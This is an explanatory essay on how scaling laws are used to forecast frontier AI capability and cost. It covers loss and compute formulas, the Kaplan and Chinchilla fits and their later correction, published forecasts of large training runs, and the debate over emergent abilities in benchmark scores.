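# Scaling Laws, Efficiency Gains and the Forecasting of Frontier AI

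## The forecasting argument and its terms

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate an AI model's performance to its size and the computing power and data used to train it. Engineers use them mainly to estimate how well a model will perform before their company spends many millions of dollars on a single training run. The researcher Sam Bowman, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced, wrote that scaling laws make it possible to precisely predict certain "coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable future models will be.

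Forecasters use the same formulas to predict the abilities and cost of future models. If performance rises with computing power, and if computing power and the efficiency of training methods both grow at measurable rates, the abilities of next year's models should be roughly predictable today. By the same reasoning, a model as good as last year's best should soon cost far less to make. Chip export rules, data-centre budgets and safety legislation all depend on guesses about what AI will be able to do in a year or two, so it matters whether this reasoning is sound.

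### What training involves

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. A training program adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called the model's parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, developers feed text through the network in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

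Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and the overall loss is the average across all tokens. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of one tenth it is 2.30, and at a probability of one it is zero. No model can reach an average of zero on real text, because people do not write predictably enough.

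Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

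Pretraining yields a base model, which developers then refine. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers can also produce some of the same skills more cheaply through distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it spreads existing capabilities to other models but does not by itself extend them.

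Inference is the use of a trained model, and inference compute is the computing power used to produce its answers. Inference compute was secondary in measuring capability until the arrival of reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. The extra computing often improves results on difficult problems, so two models with identical pretraining can now perform very differently.

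A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Benchmarks measure what people want from a model more closely than loss does, but a score cannot go above 100%, and high scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this discrepancy the "evaluation gap".

### Amodei's three dynamics

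In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 17%. A week later Dario Amodei gave a short version of the forecasting argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei heads Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek, and he states in a footnote that the essay's main goal is to defend American controls on chip exports to China. He was also among the first to document scaling laws, while at OpenAI. The essay's figures are best read as illustrations and informed guesses from an interested party.

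Amodei begins with scaling, the observation that, all else equal, more training brings smoothly better results across a range of cognitive tasks. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. *Three Observations* (2025), published a few days later by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes nearly the same relation, roughly equating a model's intelligence with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This pattern can hold for only part of any one benchmark's range, since a $10 billion model in Amodei's example would solve every task.

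The second dynamic shifts the whole curve. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, and Amodei calls the saving a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and the one that solves 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million. By his account, every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. He guessed that the combined shift had reached about fourfold a year, a figure that later measurements can test.

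Amodei argues that companies spend more on training as it gets cheaper. Better models are so valuable, in his view, that companies put the whole saving into training more capable ones and then add more money.

The third dynamic is change in what developers scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 companies began to scale RL that trains models to produce chains of thought, with large gains in mathematics, competitive programming and other reasoning tasks. Spending on this second stage was still so small that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge improvements. Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He expected this to end as everyone moved up the new scaling curve. This dynamic is the hardest to forecast because a new curve has little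 history to fit, and the old curve doesn't show when a new one will begin.

Amodei himself describes the scaling numbers as a crude average. Models have different strengths, and a single curve leaves most of those differences out.

### The premises and the two conclusions

Amodei's essay links spending on training directly to performance on tasks. The argument is easier to examine if that link is split in two, from spending to loss and from loss to skill, because loss and skill are different things and involve different kinds of evidence. The full argument is as follows.

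1. More training compute lowers a model's loss by a predictable amount.
2. Lower loss brings skills that people care about.
3. The inputs to training, compute above all, grow at known rates.
4. Efficiency gains arrive at a roughly steady rate.

Forecasters conclude from these premises that they can anticipate near-term jumps in capability, at least in outline, and that a much cheaper model of equal quality is to be expected.

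Premises 1 and 2 concern how neural networks respond to training, which researchers can study by experiment. Premises 3 and 4 concern what people will do: how much investors will pay, how many chips factories will produce, and how many useful ideas researchers will have. A pattern in what people do can end because a funding round fails, even if networks respond to training as they did before.

The conclusions also differ in how many premises they need. Forecasting a jump in capability requires the first three premises and usually the fourth. Forecasting cheaper models requires only steady efficiency gains, which make training to a fixed quality cheaper every year even if no one trains a larger model. OpenAI drew a modest version of this conclusion in a post about its 2020 study of training efficiency, suggesting that policymakers could form accurate intuitions about the changing cost of AI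 by tracking efficiency gains.

If "cheaper" means the price customers pay, however, the argument is incomplete, because that price also depends on inference, competition and profit margins. Amodei partly addresses this by asserting that shifts in the training curve also shift the inference curve. His example is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after OpenAI's original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use.

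Much of the disagreement about the first conclusion arises because "jump" can mean either a large rise in general ability from one generation of models to the next or the sudden appearance of a particular skill. The argument supports a prediction of the first kind. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that compute, algorithms and data have all grown exponentially and that continued growth would bring substantial advances, but concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. These positions are compatible with each other and with Bowman's phrase "coarse-but-useful". A policymaker cannot use the argument's premises to determine whether next year's models will find software vulnerabilities unaided.

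### Effective compute

Premises 3 and 4 describe two separate kinds of growth, and forecasters usually combine them into one quantity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines it in this way:

effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is measured relative to a reference date. Suppose that the largest training run in the reference year uses 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, the largest run uses four times as much, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and better methods reach any given result with a quarter of the compute. Matching the new run with the old methods would take 4 × 4 × 10²⁵, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute and efficiency have each grown fourfold, so effective compute has grown sixteenfold. After a second such year, it would be 256 times its reference level.

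Forecasters like to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the factors multiply and their logarithms therefore add. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, so together they make tenfold growth a year. Adding the gains from turning chatbots into agents, Aschenbrenner expected another leap by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

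Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is an example of a fuller forecast. It calculates the "physical FLOP" available in a given year from investment in training and the price-performance of hardware, then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP". It compares this with an estimate of the compute a transformative AI system would require and, for each year, gives a probability that somebody trains one.

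Many papers, including the one by Ho and colleagues, call the efficiency part "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI now prefers "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. The wider term is safer when the two are hard to tell apart.

One weakness of the definition is the risk of counting the same gain twice. Amodei plots his curve against dollars, so better chips shift it just as better algorithms do, and his fourfold guess seems to include hardware. Effective compute starts from FLOP, where better chips already appear as more training compute. Multiplying a dollar-based efficiency figure by growth in FLOP therefore counts the improvement in chips in both factors.

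Epoch AI points out two other problems. First, multiplying by a single efficiency gain assumes that an innovation helps small and large training runs equally. Some innovations are scale-dependent improvements, whose compute multiplier grows with training compute, so their gain has no single value. Second, distillation does not fit the definition well. It lets developers reach an existing level of capability with much less compute, which looks like a large efficiency gain. But a developer who uses the full compute budget on distillation does not get a model correspondingly better than the teacher, so the compute saved is little guide to how far the frontier can move.

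### Direction, rate, date and company

A forecast built this way can be right about some things and wrong about others, and people debating whether "scaling" has succeeded often fail to distinguish between these things.

The least demanding forecast is of direction, that capability will rise and the cost of a given capability will fall. A stricter version covers which skills will improve most. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he was not sure he would have predicted the particular direction of code.

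The rate of efficiency growth is harder to forecast than its direction, and small errors in the rate compound. Over three years, efficiency would increase 64-fold if it grew fourfold a year, but only 8-fold if it doubled each year.

Forecasting when a capability will arrive requires estimates of how much effective compute it needs and how fast effective compute is growing. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. It arrives in two and a half years if effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, and in five years if it grows fourfold. If the capability needs 10,000 times instead, sixteenfold growth delays it by only ten months. When growth is fast, then, misjudging the requirement changes the date little, so long as the growth continues and the capability does depend on effective compute. Amodei's January 2025 essay made a forecast of this sort, putting AI "smarter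 than almost all humans at almost all things" most likely in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026 he made the forecast conditional, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that what he calls powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for only another year or two.

A curve fitted to the whole industry cannot predict which company will reach the next point on it. Amodei regarded DeepSeek's low training cost as roughly what the trend implied, and thought the new development was that a Chinese company demonstrated it first. Predicting which company will be first requires evidence about who has the chips, money and engineers, and about how quickly one laboratory's methods spread to the others.

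## How training loss falls as compute grows

The first premise of the forecasting argument is that more training compute lowers a model's loss by a predictable amount. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to a model they can afford to train only once.

### How researchers fit a scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) ran one of the best-known of these experiments at DeepMind and reported it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one part of the study they fixed nine compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. On a fixed budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Very small models did badly because they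 had too few parameters, and very large ones because they trained on too little text, so the best size lay in between. The researchers fitted a line through the nine best sizes and extended it to a budget about 190 times the largest of the nine.

They also fitted a single formula to the final losses of their runs:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, which a fitting program adjusts until the formula matches the measured losses as closely as possible. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both terms are power laws, meaning they vary with N or D raised to a fixed exponent. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with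 logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extend the line beyond the measured data.

The standard approximation for training compute is C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explained where the 6 comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this rule with a detailed count for six of their models and found differences of at most 10%.

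### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They also trained a large model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For a model of that size the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Now suppose that the developer has ten times the compute and divides the increase evenly between model size and data. Each grows by the square root of ten, about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

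L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 0.07, or less than 4%. A model would get the same improvement by raising the probability it gave every correct token from about 14% to about 15.5%.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that, under scaling laws, each equal step down in loss multiplies the compute required. With the constants above, the multiplier rises with each step. The first fall of 0.07 takes ten times the compute, a second such fall takes roughly 35 times more, and a third takes more than 3,000 times more, because the loss is by then close to E. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues has no E, so it requires smaller increases in compute at low losses, but the increases are still large. In their fit, loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

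Ord's point is compatible with the first premise, since returns can be both small and predictable. But it means compute must keep growing by large multiples to reduce loss steadily, so the forecast depends heavily on the supply of chips, data and money.

How much the diminishing returns matter also depends on how much a small fall in loss improves a model. In the worked example, the part of the loss above E falls by 29%, from 0.25 to 0.17, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from such a floor might be the more meaningful measure. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute as Chinchilla, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0%. A small fall in loss can therefore accompany a noticeable improvement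 on a test, although predicting that improvement is a separate problem.

### Kaplan's recipe and Chinchilla's correction

Developers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data, and the first influential law led them to choose the wrong split. Kaplan and colleagues, who were mostly at OpenAI and included Amodei, found power laws linking loss to model size, data and compute. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of deviation at the upper end. They concluded from these fits that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five times larger and train it on only about twice the data.

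Developers accordingly built larger models without training them on more data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then estimated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. By their estimate, Gopher was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried. Because the same compute now produced a better model, some researchers count the correction as an efficiency gain.

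Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning rate, which sets how much the training program changes the weights at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of the amount of data, and used losses from partway through a run to stand in for the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the losses were worse than they would have been if the schedule had been planned to end there. This made short training runs look less effective than they were, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

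Scale was another part of the problem. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows the effect of scale within Chinchilla's own data. The exponent for model size is 0.67 when fitted only to the smaller pilot runs, not far from Kaplan's 0.73, but 0.48 when fitted to all 245 runs. In later studies, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) summarise in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers also blamed two choices by Kaplan and colleagues, who left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and used a warm-up period of the same length in every run.

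Kaplan and colleagues noticed in the original paper that their laws contradicted one another if extended far enough, because the recommended data grew too slowly to support the predicted loss. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models of this kind might reach their best possible performance there. Developers have since gone well past that compute and obtained better models. The contradiction reflected a poor training recipe more than a limit on what networks could learn.

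### What the refit found

Hoffmann's correction also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula's constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a graph in Hoffmann's paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They excluded five outliers, refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

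The published constants fitted the recovered data badly for two reasons. First, the Hoffmann paper gave b as 0.28 when the value in its source file was 0.2849, and this rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. Second, the fitting program stopped before it had found the best values. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed that this happened because the team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers too small. The same mistake explained the paper's implausibly narrow margins of error, which would have required some 600,000 training runs to justify.

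Chinchilla's practical advice still holds. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best division of compute, and only one of them, the formula, depended on the faulty fit. Its published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio the team used. The refitted constants also imply about 20. They do change the forecast of loss, as the worked example shows when continued with both sets of constants and the same even division of compute.

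| Training compute | Loss with published constants | Loss with refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's (5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times as much | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| No limit (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At Chinchilla's own scale, the losses predicted by the two fits differ by less than 0.04. At a thousand times the compute, the published constants predict a loss of 1.78, which is below 1.82, the limit that loss approaches but never reaches in the refit. After Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the rounding, the remaining difference between the two fits was hard to see on a graph of the original runs and mattered only for predictions outside their range.

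The main danger in extrapolating a scaling law is that several different curves can closely fit the same small runs and then diverge at larger scales, and a good fit to those runs does not show which curve is right. In tests for *Skaling* (2026), Chinchilla's formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in one large collection of runs, but its error far beyond the fitted range was about three times its error inside it. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss, which made projections from small models differ from projections from larger ones, but they left it out of their formula.

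Ordinary margins of error understate the uncertainty in a forecast because they leave out the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that even if the shape is right, uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast with each tenfold increase in compute. A change in the data or the training method can also put training loss on a different curve. In a simulation for *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals contained all the held-out larger runs only 61% of the time.

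### Forecasts of large runs

A forecast made before the result is known tests a scaling law better than goodness of fit does. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast. Engineers fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant for the irreducible loss, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with up to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results from the run, they predicted its final loss on internal OpenAI code that they had kept out of the training data. The report's graph shows GPT-4's loss almost exactly on the fitted curve.

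The result mattered because it covered such a large gap in compute and concerned the most capable model of its day. However, it is hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training compute, and reported the forecast only afterward, together with the outcome. The company also forecast scores on part of a programming benchmark, which is a different and harder kind of prediction.

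Marin, a project that develops language models in public, has since predicted the final loss of a model and published the prediction before it knew the result. The model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. It is the largest in Marin's Delphi suite, a family of models trained to one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The prediction drew on runs with 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's information page for one of the smaller models.

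The project then switched to a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reported that a 129-billion-parameter model of this type came within 1% of its published forecast. The next model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of its final score on Paloma, a standard measure of loss across many kinds of text. Counting only active parameters, this run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 25 times as much as the largest Delphi model. A couple of weeks into training, Hall described it as going "almost boringly well" and in line with predictions. That is weaker evidence than the Delphi result, because the forecast was for the end of the run. Pretraining finished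 on 5 November 2026, according to Dial (2026) in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.

Percentage errors in loss make such forecasts look better than they are, because loss changes so little as compute grows. With Chinchilla's published constants, and near Chinchilla's scale, a 1% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.7. A 0.2% error is equivalent to misjudging it by about 11%, which is still impressive across a 300-fold gap.

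The choice of curve mattered for Delphi too. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to 81 of the smaller Delphi runs and extended it to seven larger ones. Its predictions of loss were off by 0.149 on average, about twice the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute in the worked example, though the two losses were measured on different text. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018. Both forecasts were based on the same family of models, so a smooth trend did not guarantee an accurate prediction.

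OpenAI and Marin also had advantages that most forecasters lack, since they knew their own data and training methods and designed their small runs to resemble the large one. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants in a scaling law depend on how the developer divides text into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. An outsider predicting the loss of a company's next model has no matching set of small runs to start from. The successful forecasts therefore support the first premise more strongly for a developer scaling up a known recipe than for a whole industry whose recipes keep changing.

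### Why loss might follow a power law

A theory that explained the curve could help forecasters judge how far to trust it. Most proposed explanations are based on the structure of the data.

One explanation starts from the data's dimension, d, which is the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. A model has to estimate what happens between the examples it has seen, and its error depends on how far apart they are. Halving the gaps takes twice as many examples if they vary along a line, four times as many if they vary across a flat surface, and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. With D examples, the typical gap is therefore proportional to D^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to some power of the gap, it follows a power law in the amount of data, with a small exponent when d is large. A similar argument applies to model size if extra parameters let the network treat smaller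 regions separately. Language varies in many ways, which would account for the slow fall in loss. Kaplan and colleagues pointed to simpler statistical models in which the exponent is, very roughly, the inverse of the number of relevant features.

The American physics and AI institute IAIFI describes a related theory based on how much the data vary in each direction. A few directions account for much of the variation, and the rest contribute less and less, following a power law. Larger models trained on more data capture more of the weak directions, so the loss also follows a power law. In this theory, it is best to increase model size and data in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended from experiments.

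Another explanation, known as the quantization model, treats language as a long list of separate skills, some needed far more often than others. Training teaches the most frequently used skills first, because they reduce the loss most. Suppose the skill in position k on the list is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s), where s is a positive constant, and each missing skill adds the same loss whenever it is needed. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss from the remaining skills is proportional to their total frequency, which is roughly proportional to 1/nˢ. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, loss above the floor is a power law in model size. In this account, a model may learn each skill quite suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly, because the average combines a huge number of skills.

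None of these theories guarantees that an extrapolation will hold. Each one derives a power law by assuming some regularity in the data, such as a fixed dimension or frequencies that keep declining at the same rate. Researchers can check that regularity only over the range they have measured. If rare skills are rarer than the pattern implies, or if developers run short of ordinary text and switch to another kind, loss can depart from the extrapolated curve. The theories also do little to predict the exponents. The mathematical results that Hoffmann and colleagues cite for simple cases suggest exponents of about one half, while their fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that without a solid theory it was difficult to say when their laws could be trusted, and later explanations have not removed that difficulty.

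There is also evidence that the exponent depends on the model's design as well as the training text. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, the design on which modern language models are based, and small LSTMs, an earlier design. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to LSTMs in 2016 would have been too pessimistic about the following decade, even if the curve described the models of the time well.

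## Predicting benchmark scores from loss and compute

The second premise of the forecasting argument is that lower loss brings skills that people care about. This is true across many skills taken together, but loss is an average over all tokens, so a change in any one skill barely affects it. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 0.1 to 1. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to zero, but the overall loss falls by only 0.0000023, so nobody could tell from the scaling law that the model had mastered arithmetic.

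Forecasters therefore need a second relationship, one that connects loss or compute to the score on a particular test.

### Converting loss into a score

The most common approach has two steps. A researcher first uses a scaling law to predict a large model's loss from small ones. The researcher then plots benchmark accuracy against loss for models that already exist, fits a curve, and reads off the accuracy at the predicted loss. The curve is often an S-shaped logistic function:

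accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score a model would get by guessing, and a + b is the highest score it can reach. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between those levels. The constant k sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

Suppose an invented test has four options per question, so b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, with L₀ = 1 and k = −5. As loss falls in equal steps from 2.0 to 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, accuracy rises from 25.5% to 28.6%, 45.2%, 79.8% and 96.4%. The third step adds 35 percentage points, compared with 3 for the first. A forecaster whose small models all have losses above 1.6 sees an almost flat line and has little evidence about where the steep part begins.

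Researchers differ over which loss to use and which score to predict. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) uses the loss on ordinary web text to predict a model's average error over a set of benchmarks. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) predicts scores on individual multiple-choice tests from the probability that small models assign to the correct answers.

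Meta used the second kind of loss to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It related training compute to the loss on the correct answers, and then related that loss to accuracy. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimated the final score. Meta filled in the upper part of the curve relating loss to accuracy with older models trained with more compute than its small test runs. A developer can't do this if its next model will surpass every existing one.

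Even a perfect forecast of the loss on correct answers would not fully determine a model's benchmark score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models place on the wrong options. For example, two models that each give the right option a probability of 0.3 have the same loss on it. If one spreads the rest as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, it answers correctly, but if the other puts 0.5 on a single wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

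### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Amodei, wrote that large models' loss is predictable but their specific abilities are not. They compared loss to seasonal averages and specific abilities to daily weather, since single data points can vary much more than broad averages.

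The clearest example from Ganguli and colleagues was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues also raised a problem that extrapolation can't solve, because forecasters can only extrapolate scores on tests that exist. People can ask a language model about anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to try the right input.

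Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name and definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then climbed. The amount of compute at which the climb began differed between models. On one arithmetic test, it was about 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and 10²³ FLOP for Google's LaMDA.

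One of their cases shows how scores that stay flat as compute grows can mislead. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even when trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored clearly above chance.

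In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps come instead from the researcher's choice of metric. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer, which can make steady improvement look like a leap. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models do perform better but that he saw no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

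For example, suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, its errors at different steps are independent, and each tenfold increase in compute adds about ten percentage points to its accuracy on a single step. Its chance of completing the task is then that accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Training compute (relative) | Accuracy on one step | Average steps correct | All ten steps correct |
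|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

With partial credit, the model improves steadily. With all-or-nothing scoring, it gains less than 3 points over the first hundredfold increase in compute and more than 55 points over the last tenfold increase. The size of the test also matters. On a test of 100 such tasks, the smallest model would score zero about nine times out of ten, so a graph would show no ability.

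Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even while scores stayed near chance. But they could not use that loss to predict where the scores would rise. They also found jumps on classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit cannot be the explanation.

Another objection is that users may need every step to be correct. A program with nine correct steps out of ten may not run, and a proof with one false step is not a proof. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump. This is more important to a forecaster than whether the jump is "real", because a smooth metric helps only if someone chose it beforehand and knows how to convert it into the score that matters.

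Some jumps also appear under continuous metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on certain tasks improved only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the metric was continuous. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. If success depends partly on the random starting point, a smooth rise in the probability of success can look like a jump when a developer trains only one model of each size.

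*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores

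The ten-step example also suggests a remedy, which is to take the logarithm of the score. This turns the tenth power into a multiplication by ten, so the logarithm of the task score changes as smoothly as that of the single-step score. If one logarithm follows a power law in compute, the other does too, with the same exponent. However, measuring success rates close to zero requires many attempts.

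OpenAI used this approach to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that produce a working program. Engineers fitted the formula

average of −log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. They restricted the fit to problems that every model in it could solve at least once, given enough attempts.

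OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report's graph shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

The forecast shows that a company can predict a useful skill across a thousandfold gap in compute, at least for the average of a group of problems. But the method could not cover the hardest problems, which small models almost never solve, and those are where a new ability would appear. OpenAI also acknowledged that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

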